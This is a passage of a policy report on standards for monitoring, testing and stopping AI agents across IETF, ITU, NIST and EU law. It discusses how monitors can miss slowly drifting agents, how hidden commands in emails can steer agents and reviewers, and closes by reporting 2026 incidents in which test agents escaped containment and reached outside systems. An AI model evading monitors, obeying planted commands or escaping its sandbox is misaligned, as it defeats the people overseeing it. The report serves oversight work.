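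If the purchasing agent normally places three orders a week, all with known vendors and during office hours, an order to a new vendor at three in the morning is worth checking. Monitoring for unusual behaviour might miss the double payment, because both amounts are ordinary. False alarms are also likely, for example when a company opens a new office and suddenly needs many licences. If a monitor keeps updating its baseline, an agent whose behaviour changes slowly may never trigger an alert.

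Decoys avoid some of these problems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies suggest placing decoys, or "canaries", where an agent should never go. A company could leave a fake API key in a shared folder and raise an alarm if any agent tried it. No legitimate task needs the key, so an alarm would almost certainly mean that something was wrong. According to the TechRadar piece, the agencies' document lists the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network as places to monitor, but omits logins and tokens. The omission is odd because agents in business use do most of their work through logins and tokens.

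Monitoring methods in general are still immature. In March, NIST (2026) reported on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI systems after deployment. It found gaps, open questions and repeated calls for more guidance.

### Tests of an agent's security

Monitoring starts once an agent is in use, when a mistake may already cost money. ITU-T's Study Group 17 is preparing a technical report, XSTR.sem-AIA, on how to test an agent's security. *LS on SG17 new work item XSTR.sem-AIA* (2026) lists four capabilities for which the report will define indicators and recommend test methods. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

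| Capability | Possible test of the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Perception and cognition | Hide a command in a supplier's email and see whether the agent follows it |
| Planning | Offer a cheaper route that skips a required approval |
| Memory | Plant a false bank account number in one task and check whether the agent uses it in the next |
| Action | Give the agent a tool it has no permission to use and record whether it tries |

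The group set up this item in December 2025, mainly to help providers find weaknesses early. As a technical report, it can recommend tests but not require them. Its scope does not mention stopping the agent. The focus group plans broader criteria and benchmarks for trustworthiness, which include human oversight and traceability.

Good tests are difficult to write. Koch and Wellbrock cite research in which a benchmark's design overstated or understated agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms. They also cite Agent-SafetyBench, a 2024 set of 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 agents scored above 60%. That result is out of date because today's agents are far more capable, but benchmark design is still a problem.

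NIST is taking another approach, based on security controls instead of test scores. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists controls for any computer system. One control requires audit records to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. An "overlay" adapts the catalogue to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supplementary guidance. Of the five overlays NIST has proposed, one is for single agents and one is for several agents working together.

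Neither agent overlay exists yet, even as a public draft. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. Its page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which records the project's change of name on 20 October, has no draft text for the other overlays. The overlays will also concentrate on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the usual aims of computer security. They should help protect the purchasing agent from attackers, but may help less if it pays twice without having been attacked.

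### Certifying the company and testing the stop button

A supplier may answer questions about its agent by presenting a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This 2023 standard sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures with which an organisation runs its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, so that a certificate from a competent auditor means roughly the same everywhere.

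An auditor checking a company against ISO/IEC 42001 may well ask how the company verifies its agents and whether it keeps event logs, because an annex to the standard lists controls on both. But the company sets its own verification criteria. If those criteria don't cover stopping an agent, the company can pass the audit with an agent that keeps running after someone presses the stop button. ISO/IEC 42006 does not change this, because it applies to auditors rather than the companies they audit.

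To test the stop button, a tester could give the agent a batch of licence renewals in a copy of the real system with no money in it. She would press stop at a random moment, then record how long the agent keeps acting, how many orders and payments it still sends, whether its sub-agents stop too, and what state it leaves the orders in. She would repeat the test with slow connections, half-sent payments and an email containing an instruction to ignore interruptions.

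If an agent stops correctly in all 300 trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time under similar conditions. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials with no failures. Changing the model could invalidate these results.

No published standard appears to require this test of an AI agent, so there is no pass mark either. Several texts come close:

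- **ISO/IEC TS 8200** covers testing whether a system is controllable, but leaves the acceptable time to the designer.
- **IEEE 7009** covers how to measure and test whether an autonomous system fails safely. An agent can do well on this and still respond slowly to a person.
- **The European draft on human oversight** covers intervention functions and reaction times, but is not final and does not mention agents.
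- **The practices of NIST, NSA and CISA** include testing controls before use, and checking that shutdown mechanisms and logging work before agents restart. They are voluntary, and The Vanguard USA's account mentions no time limit.

A single pass mark would not suit every agent, since the acceptable delay depends on the task. ISO 13855, a machinery standard, bases the distance between a machine and the light beam that stops it on how fast a hand moves and how long the machine takes to stop. A standard for agents could likewise limit the harm an agent can do after being told to stop, for example to one payment or 5,000 euros, and let each supplier work out how quickly its agent has to react.

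### Who reviews the agents' work

This evidence is of little use if nobody examines it. A company whose agents make a thousand purchases a day produces more records than its staff can read. The company could have another agent review them, but that agent may make the same mistakes, particularly if it runs on the same model. A command hidden in a supplier's email can also manipulate the reviewing agent if it reads the email. The problem is worse in emergencies. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk.

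One option is for people to review only a selection, and Shahid and colleagues give an example of a rule for choosing it. A person reviews everything while an agent is on trial. Once the agent is in full use, a person still reviews every high-risk task and every result for which the model's reported confidence is below 0.70. For the rest, a spot check is enough between 0.70 and 0.85, and above 0.85 the company may review samples or skip the review. The rule's weakness is again that it relies on the model's own confidence, which Shahid and colleagues warn may not be comparable between models.

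Random samples don't depend on the model's confidence, but they miss rare errors. Suppose the manager reads 50 of the day's 1,000 purchases. If one purchase is wrong, she has a 5% chance of seeing it. If 20 are wrong, she has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling is therefore better for finding recurring faults, such as an agent always leaving out the tax, than for finding a single fraudulent payment.

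Another reply is that much of the checking needs neither a person nor a language model. Ordinary software can compare all 1,000 payments with the orders and invoices, and it will find the second 4,800-euro payment every time if both payments carry the same order number. Persuasive text has no effect on this comparison, though the software can't judge whether an invoice is fraudulent.

AI reviewers may be useful for what is left, if the company tests them too. According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies advise operators to have both people and AI systems attack their monitors to find weaknesses, and to bring in independent external auditors. A purchasing company could do this on a small scale by giving the reviewing agent the deliberate-mismatch test that Schrock suggests for human approvers. It could also choose a reviewer built on a different model and show it the order and the invoice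 without the supplier's emails. These measures reduce shared mistakes, but nobody has established how much, and two models trained on similar text may still misread the same contract.

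## How the bodies coordinate, and where their work overlaps

Suppose the second payment of 4,800 euros has reached the payment firm's agent and the manager wants to stop it. She needs an identifier that both companies recognise, a message that cancels the task, and a way to revoke the token that authorises it. The IETF is working on the identifier, the Linux Foundation hosts the protocol that includes the cancel message, and the OpenID Foundation wrote the format for revocation notices. Each body sets its own scope, and they coordinate through formal letters and through people who take part in several of them.

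### Letters and shared participants

Standards bodies call these letters liaison statements. The sender marks each one "for information" or "for action" and can set a deadline, but the recipient has no duty to act or reply. Some recipients still reply, as ETSI's zero-touch group did in *LS/i/r on AI agent related activities in ITU-T SG13* (2026), which responds to Study Group 13's summary of its own work on AI agents.

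The ITU's Study Group 17 wrote to the IETF about AI at least four times in less than a year, mostly to two bodies that lead the IETF. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) looks after relations with other organisations, and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, approves new working groups and standards. In late 2025, ITU-T (2025) asked both bodies to comment on a workshop report by 1 December. The IETF's page for that letter still showed "Action Needed" the following March, so either nobody had replied or the page was out of date. ITU-T's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026) followed on 30 January. Three days later, ITU-T told the IETF's security directors about its planned report on testing agents.

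People who take part in several bodies often carry more information between them than the letters do. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, spoke at both of the IETF's July sessions on new agent groups. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) proposed coordinating with open-source projects such as MCP and A2A mainly "by way of common participants". This is quick, but it depends on which participants' employers pay for travel, and a participant can't commit either body to anything.

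### Study Group 17's requests to the IETF

The longest of the four letters is dated 26 June 2026. In it, ITU-T Study Group 17 described its 25 work items on agents and made six requests, with a deadline of 31 August:

1. The IAB should share the IETF's plans for the security, identity and trust of agents, and explore new ways of working together.
2. The IESG should identify overlaps, ideally by drawing up its own table that maps IETF work to the ITU's items.
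3. The IAB, the IESG and the relevant working groups should take part in a workshop on 9 July and in the ITU's focus group on trust and identity.
4. The two organisations should agree on a common identity stack for agents and humans, meaning a shared set of layers for establishing who is acting. X.dpidm-aAI, the ITU's planned guidelines on managing agents' identities, would be the first candidate.
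5. The IETF should propose concrete ways to align the leadership of the two organisations.
6. IETF groups should invite Study Group 17 to present its results at their July meeting in Vienna.

The mapping table is the most practical of these requests. Study Group 17 argued that only the IESG knows the IETF's structure well enough to produce it. The IETF had already begun similar work. An IETF session in March set out to summarise agent work at W3C, the Linux Foundation and 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*.

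The request for a common identity stack is much harder to grant. IETF working groups decide technical content by rough consensus, so the IAB and IESG could not grant it by letter. By September, the IETF's WIMSE group had adopted its own draft on agent identity, which covers much of the same ground. Aligning the two leaderships, an idea Study Group 17 did not elaborate on, would not settle this either.

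The letter also shows how differently the two organisations share documents. Study Group 17 linked to six background documents that only people with an ITU member's account can open. An IETF participant without an account could read the requests but not the workshop reports behind them. To make up for this, the group offered IETF participants free places at its restricted meetings as invited experts.

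ITU-T (2026) lists a reply from the IETF that was approved on 1 September, a day after the deadline. By then, the July workshop and the Vienna meeting were both over. The ITU filed the reply as IETF's *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026) for a meeting that began on 7 September, and assigned it to the whole group and to the teams on identity and AI security. Only people with ITU accounts can open that copy, and the text was not found on the IETF's public pages, so it is unknown which of the six requests the IETF accepted.

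### How the IETF tests a proposal: agentproto

Before the IETF creates a working group, supporters usually present the idea at an open session called a BoF ("birds of a feather"). They bring a draft charter setting out the proposed group's scope. Participants give their opinions at the session, and the IESG later decides whether to approve a charter.

The session on agentproto, short for Agent Communication Protocols, took place in Vienna on 23 July 2026. Krishnan had expected about 200 people, and the IETF recorded 368. The nine proponents included employees of Huawei, Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba. They proposed three kinds of document:

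- **A session protocol**, which would let agents and tools keep up a long exchange involving voice, text and data, and recover it after a failure.
- **A framework**, which would describe how this protocol fits together with existing standards for identity, authorisation and transport.
- **Supporting papers** on use cases, requirements and gaps in current protocols.

At the end, the chairs asked eight questions. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) gives the results:

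| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
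| Would you help write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These counts are not binding, and the chairs planned to confirm them on a mailing list. The minutes are still a draft, which co-chair Orie Steele compiled with an AI agent from the human note-takers' record, the chat and the slides. At least one news report overstates the result. *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) gives the correct count of 38 to 124 on scope but says that the group "was chartered", although a show of hands cannot charter a group.

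About 77% of those with an opinion rejected the scope, yet 75% wanted a group based on the same draft charter. The minutes suggest that this was because participants wanted different changes to the scope. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of functions that would make something new work. Stephen Farrell would have dropped the framework because he worried that nobody had shown how to pass complicated authorisation information around safely. Others wanted to add signals that help applications detect misuse, or more on revocation, for example. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, noted that "not correct" should not be confused with "not complete". The count therefore shows that the scope needed rewriting, but not whether it should be narrowed or expanded.

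Taddei also took part in this debate. He opposed the framework, wanted the group to focus on mixing voice, text and video, and asked it to use the ITU's work instead of redefining identity. His position is close to the division of labour in his group's letter, and shows that the ITU's view reached the IETF nearly six weeks before the formal reply.

### Approval and override in the agentproto proposal

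The proposed charter in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) covers human approval. It excludes work to stop models from making things up, but allows a protocol to limit the damage by asking the user to confirm. The framework would also cover how to request confirmation before an agent acts and what evidence to keep. Two of the proponents, Jonathan Rosenberg and Cullen Jennings, also wrote the expired CHEQ draft, whose central idea has returned in this broader proposal. The charter excludes user interface design, so the payment firm might learn that the manager confirmed the purchase, but no rule would govern how clearly her screen showed the price.

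The charter provides for revoking an agent's access separately from its user's and for ending a session, but it does not mention override by name. In its most relevant example, a traveller tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The order has to pass through several agents and companies, and may have to interrupt a large data transfer already under way.

The manager needs the same thing when she wants to cancel the second payment and keep the first. Revoking the agent's token is too broad, because it also blocks legitimate work. A session protocol that carried partial cancellations between companies would fill a gap, though the payment firm's agent would still have to act on them. Pamela Dingle pointed out at the session that sessions are easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available.

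It is unclear what became of the proposal. In early July, before the session, the group's page, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, listed it as "Not chartered yet". The organisers left Vienna planning to set up a new mailing list and revise the charter. No announcement of an approved charter has been found since, including after the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco.

### DAWN: a narrower proposal succeeds

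DAWN deals with an earlier step, in which a client (an agent or other software) finds an agent to work with. Its supporters began with a broad proposal, *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities* (Farrel, 2026), to let the components of many kinds of distributed system find each other. In the approved name, the acronym stands for "Discovery of Agents With Names".

Participants in DAWN's session on 21 July argued at length over scope (IETF, 2026). Rosenberg considered discovery across the whole internet unsolvable and wanted to exclude it. Others said trust belonged in scope because an agent found on the open internet might be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, insisted on a narrow scope but ended the session unsure whether the IETF would charter a group.

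The steering group then examined the charter line by line. Any member can block a text until its supporters have dealt with that member's objection. The IETF's ballot page shows that Roman Danyliw did so on 31 August. He asked what separated discovery "between organizations" from discovery on the internet, and whether the charter's promise to "consider" security properties meant the working group could ignore them.

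The approved charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), dated 22 October, is clearer on both points. It allows discovery on a local network, within an organisation, and between cooperating parties that already trust each other. It requires the group to protect discovery information against tampering, rather than only consider doing so. An earlier version, in the IETF's announcement texts, had set December 2027 as the date for submitting the protocol. DAWN was an active working group when the November meeting began.

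Human approval and override are outside DAWN's scope. The charter also excludes managing agents' identities, evaluating whether to trust them and searching the wider internet, so DAWN would not help the purchasing agent find an unknown translation firm during a task. DAWN could still help stop an agent if the basic information about each agent included an address for cancellation requests. The charter mentions an agent's type, how to reach it, its protocol and its services, so someone would have to propose adding that address.

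DAWN lists AGENTPROTO among the groups it will coordinate with. This suggests that the IETF expects AGENTPROTO's work to continue, but it does not prove that the IETF has approved that work.

### Overlap inside the ITU

The ITU's study groups have a common membership and an advisory group above them, yet several are working on related parts of the same problem. The table compares their subjects, based on titles and published outlines.

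| ITU group | Document | Subject | Nearest other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study Group 11 | QSTR.ACC | Signalling between agents that work together | A2A and the agentproto proposal |
| Study Group 20 | Y.Agentic-AIoT | Functions of agents that work with connected devices | Study Group 17's security requirements for agents |
| Study Group 21 | F.748.93 | Framework and requirements for agent interoperability | Study Group 17's X.S-AIAI, on how agents call other agents |
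| Focus group on trust and identity | Reference architectures | Identity, trust, discovery and interoperability | DAWN and F.748.93 |

ITU-T's study groups notify each other of new work in this area, but the notices don't settle who should do it. In October 2025, Study Group 20 sent Study Group 17 ITU-T's *LS/i on the initiation of a new work item* (2025). Study Group 11 informed Study Groups 13, 17 and 21, along with 3GPP and the IETF, through ITU-T's *LS/o on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026).

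Study Groups 17 and 21 are now discussing a specific text. Study Group 21 wrote to Study Group 17 about F.748.93, which already has the kind of number that the ITU gives to finished Recommendations. *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026), submitted in August by the Ukrainian company Management Company Elixir, suggests how Study Group 17 should respond. A single company can therefore draft the position that one ITU group takes towards another, although the group still has to accept it.

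Engineers working on security and on interoperability both have to decide what happens when a call ends early, so the overlap could affect override. Suppose the interoperability text let a called agent finish its task after the caller had lost its permission, while the invocation text required it to stop at once. A payment firm could then comply with the ITU document on interoperability and still violate the one on invocation.

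Work on trust frameworks overlaps even within Study Group 17. Its general security team is writing a framework for telecommunications (XSTR.trust). Its AI security team is surveying existing frameworks for agents (XSTR.ltf-AAI) and designing a new one for agents in telecommunications networks (X.Max-trust). The focus group on trust and identity, which reports to Study Group 17, is also to produce trust frameworks, but it is supposed to avoid subjects that a study group has already taken up. That will be difficult unless the chairs treat XSTR.ltf-AAI as a survey for the focus group to use and limit X.Max-trust to telecommunications networks.

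The focus group plans to produce a roadmap to coordinate standards work across expert communities, which could reduce the duplication (IT-Online, *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*, 2026). The group can describe who should do what, but other organisations don't have to follow its plan.

### Invitations to the OpenID Foundation and others

Study Group 17 has invited outside bodies to the focus group. ITU-T sent its *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* to the OpenID Foundation for action. ITU-T (2026) sent the same invitation, dated 30 July, to ISO and IEC's subcommittees on security and AI. ITU-T (2026) also sent a copy to the GSMA, the association of mobile operators, and asked it to respond by 30 September.

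The link to the OpenID Foundation matters most for stopping an agent. The foundation's CAEP format already carries notices that a session has ended, while the focus group may study what evidence should lead a company to withdraw its trust. The focus group could describe when to cut an agent off, and companies could use CAEP to notify each other. If the focus group designed its own notice format instead, the purchasing company and the payment firm might support different formats.

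### The case for a treaty body

Supporters of the ITU argue that trust between agents from different countries needs rules that governments have helped to write. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the focus group, told IT-Online that common international foundations should establish who agents are, when others can trust them and how people stay in control. She wants these in place before agents routinely negotiate and make decisions for people.

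Governments also hold information that no protocol can supply. Many of them run the registers that show who may act for a company or a child. In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer assesses how well existing public systems can answer the questions a service must ask before it lets an agent act:

| Question | Her assessment |
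|---|---|
| Who approved the action? | Strong |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Is this specific action within the agent's authority? | To be built |

Governments already use such systems. Abu Dhabi renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and people in Ukraine can request income certificates through a chat interface. The World Bank and the ITU are now asking governments for more examples. The focus group planned its first meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris. Participation is free and requires only an ITU account.

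This gives countries without large technology companies a formal place in the discussion, which the IETF doesn't offer because it has no national votes. But it doesn't guarantee them influence, since many delegations from poorer countries lack the time and money to take part, and East Asian delegates dominate Study Group 17. Experts can join the focus group without paying a membership fee, but sending them to Paris still costs money.

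For override, a treaty body can help most by helping to establish who may give the order. If the payment firm receives a request to stop a payment, it needs to know that the manager speaks for her company. Otherwise, a competitor could impersonate her and halt the company's purchases. Eichholtzer rates this link as weak. Her list of what each grant of authority should record includes the grant's status, which could show that it has been withdrawn, but omits who may withdraw it. The ITU could usefully add that. It is less suited to specifying the cancel message, because agent protocols are outside the focus group's remit and developers already use other protocols.

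### The case for open technical communities

The argument for the IETF is that the people who build systems should decide how those systems connect, through a process anyone can join and inspect. Outsiders can read almost every objection to agentproto and DAWN, and Danyliw's questions visibly improved the DAWN charter. The ITU, by contrast, keeps its copy of the IETF's reply behind a login. Forkast adds the political argument that the IETF has to vet proposals from large telecommunications firms carefully so that a standard doesn't favour one commercial ecosystem or geopolitical bloc.

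But the people who attend may not be the ones who would build the protocols. At the agentproto session, 137 people offered to write or review drafts, and only 42 said they would implement the protocols. The comparison is rough, because the chairs added the implementation question during the session and far fewer people answered it. The gap is still a concern for a body whose authority depends on working software.

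The IETF could make it possible to send a stop order reliably between companies. Its groups cover identity, access tokens and transport, and agentproto may add sessions. Its draft charter excludes both the manager's screen and the way agents make decisions. An IETF protocol could therefore deliver the manager's order intact to an agent whose developer has decided to ignore it. A regulator or a contract would have to require the developer to comply.

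### The case for industry protocols

The case for MCP and A2A is simpler: developers already use them. At the agentproto session, Santosh Pallagatti asked why their communities should rebuild on a new IETF foundation when both protocols already handle sessions and context at scale. US policy also leans towards industry. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, says the term "industry-led" suggests that NIST intends to coordinate standards rather than impose them.

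Industry projects can also test an idea before they standardise it. In August, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project chartered a working group on agents. The group's job is to resolve ambiguities in how a task begins, continues and ends, and to move the "Tasks" feature into the core protocol once feedback from implementers has stabilised it. It must also evaluate new proposals through prototypes before advancing them. A clear rule about when a task has ended may be more useful to someone trying to stop an agent than a general principle of human control.

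Rapid changes to MCP make more work for people whose systems depend on it. Maxwell Gerber told the agentproto session that the next version of MCP would remove sessions, so that each request stands alone. Rosenberg saw MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed. If the purchasing company had built its stop button to end an MCP session, it would have to change the button to cancel the task or revoke the token.

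Industry protocols also have to connect with each other. Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages. If every pair of 24 frameworks needed its own connector, developers would have to maintain 276 connectors (24 × 23 ÷ 2), and a stop order might fail at any of them. A2A can cancel a task today, but the cancellation won't reach a service that the payment firm's agent has called through a protocol that doesn't recognise that task.

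### Who joins the parts together

None of the three kinds of body can make an override work alone. Public authorities can help establish that the manager has authority, standards from the IETF and the OpenID Foundation can carry proof of that authority and withdraw access, and MCP or A2A can cancel the task. All these systems have to refer to the same piece of work. A2A uses a task identifier and CAEP a session identifier, while speakers at the agentproto session discussed a "mission" that would cover everything an agent does towards one goal. If the payment firm cannot match these identifiers, it may receive a valid stop order and not know which payment to stop.

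The agentproto framework is the most direct attempt to describe how such parts fit together, and it drew some of the strongest criticism. Eliot Lear warned that an earlier IETF framework had arguably never been deployed, but he thought setting out the connections could reveal what was missing. The ITU's roadmap might also reveal gaps, starting from requirements. Both are still only plans, and the framework's opponents reasonably argue that somebody should build an example first.

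For override, that example could be small. One vendor's purchasing agent would send two payments to a test bank through another vendor's payment agent, and a manager would cancel only the second. If the cancellation failed, engineers from the different bodies could see where it stopped, which identifier was lost and whose specification needed to change.

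## What makes a voluntary standard binding

Even if a published standard described exactly how a payment agent must respond when a manager cancels one of two payments, the payment firm could ignore it. The standard would define the cancel message and perhaps a time limit, but not which companies must build the function, who checks that it works, or what happens to a firm whose agent makes the cancelled payment anyway.

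Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments impose and enforce duties, and independent evaluators verify compliance. A document from the ITU, the IETF or NIST therefore gains force only when someone with power over a company, such as a lawmaker, large customer or court, relies on it.

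### How EU law gives a standard legal effect

The EU has the most formal method. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes it roughly as follows:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, one of which is human oversight.
2. Their joint committee writes the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers but do not take part in the drafting.
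3. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews whether it matches the AI Act.
4. If it does, a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a system which conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

This "presumption of conformity" moves the burden of proof to the regulator. Suppose a regulator suspects that a recruiting agent keeps sending rejections after someone has pressed stop. If the provider followed a cited standard on human oversight, the regulator has to prove that the agent breaks the Act. The standard is still voluntary, but a provider that uses its own method has the extra work of showing that the method is good enough.

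A standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the requirements it covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, reports that the Commission has cited its first standard under the Act, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management under Article 17. Following EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption under Article 14, on human oversight. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption at all, because the Commission considers that standard's aims and definitions too different from those of the Act.

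A product's maker does most of the checking before the product goes on sale. Among the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. The provider of a recruiting agent can therefore assess its own stop function, and the agent may reach the market before any outsider has tested that function.

Regulators can step in afterwards by demanding information and imposing fines. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises an agent when the same corporate group built both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, and national authorities supervise most of the others. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or, for a large company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is more.

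A committee's text can shift the burden of proof, so outsiders have a strong interest in how the committee writes it. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness about this work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

### The new dates, and what happens if the standard is late

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers gave the late arrival of standards as one of their main reasons. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the aim is to give companies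 access to the standards before the duties apply.

The schedule for the draft on human oversight is still tight. The German enquiry was due to close on 7 October 2026, just under 14 months before the first deadline. In that time, CEN and CENELEC have to deal with the comments and publish the standard, the Commission has to review and cite it, and providers have to adapt their products. If the standard is published but not cited, providers can work from it but get no presumption of conformity.

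The dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standard isn't ready. Providers would then have to work out for themselves how quickly a person must be able to intervene. JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act* explains that the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. It may do so only if no suitable standard is cited or likely to be cited within a reasonable period. The European Commission's *Article 41* page shows that these specifications also carry a presumption of conformity, so they would give providers the same legal protection. However, Commission officials would have to settle technical questions that the committee has spent years on.

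Another provision delays the effect further. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a recruiting agent in November 2027, it can keep selling that agent after December without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. Providers often replace the language models in their agents, so it will matter a great deal whether a new language model counts as a significant change.

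The Commission's draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk partly cover chains of agents. According to a summary on Mondaq, the Commission would treat agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose as one system. A provider could not avoid the Act by splitting recruitment between a ranking agent, a reference-checking agent and a translation agent. Having a recruiter approve each rejection would not avoid it either, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. But classing the three agents as one system does not give the recruiter a way to stop the two that other firms run.

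None of this covers the licence renewal, which is not normally high-risk, so only the contract with the payment firm could require a stop function there.

### How NIST guidance becomes an obligation

NIST's guidance on agents, including the October incident practices, is voluntary, as is the advice from CISA and its partners. Older NIST documents show how other people's decisions can make such guidance binding.

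Government contracts are the most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding. The US Defense Department required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to implement SP 800-171, a NIST list of security requirements, by the end of 2017. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle claims that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in contracts with the department and NASA. The settlement did not establish liability, but it shows that a NIST text can have financial consequences once a contract requires compliance with it. An agency that buys AI agents could likewise require suppliers to test their shutdown mechanisms as the October practices recommend.

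State laws can reward companies for following the guidance without requiring them to do so. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 takes a similar approach to AI. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

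Courts can also require precautions that no rule demands. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. Most tug owners did not supply radios, yet the appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. A customer harmed by an agent that nobody could stop might use NIST's practices as evidence that the developer knew of a reasonable precaution. The tug case concerned available equipment rather than published guidance, so it supports this argument only by analogy.

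Legislation on AI itself is uneven. Biometric Update cites a comparison by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who finds that a federal process under a presidential order is voluntary, while California imposes binding duties.

The federal government has also intervened without waiting for a standard. In June it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. According to Fortune (2026), the administration more broadly restricted and selectively released advanced models that summer, with few rules and little transparency. Identity standards are meant to provide the technical means to apply a binding order like the June directive only to the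 people it covers.

### Agents that escaped from tests

Several incidents in 2026 strengthened the demand for binding rules. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped containment during an evaluation in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data.

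Anthropic reported that its systems had reached external computers after a configuration error gave them internet access during an evaluation. Meta disclosed a similar case, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

The companies were testing these agents, so no customer had deployed them and no user could stop them. Public debate had mostly been about what an agent might do for its user. The incidents shifted it towards what developers do before release and whether anyone outside the company can check this.

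At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states assess the most advanced models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents.

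### Whether the standards reach a developer's laboratory

Most of the standards and drafts on overseeing agents would have done little to prevent these escapes. An agent that breaks in through a security flaw skips the steps where CHEQ would ask a person to confirm the action and where a service would check the agent's access token. A revocation notice would have reached Hugging Face only if the two companies had agreed beforehand to exchange such notices.

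The European standard on human oversight would probably not have applied either, because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The Act covers tests in real-world conditions, but that exception suits a planned trial with real users better than an accidental escape.

The Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant. Developers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they meet these duties, but the European Union notes in its amending regulation that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

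ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability, could apply in a laboratory if the developer chose to use it. The October practices fit that setting best because they deal mainly with training and testing. A check of the controls before each test might well have caught Anthropic's configuration error. But the practices appeared three months after the Hugging Face incident.

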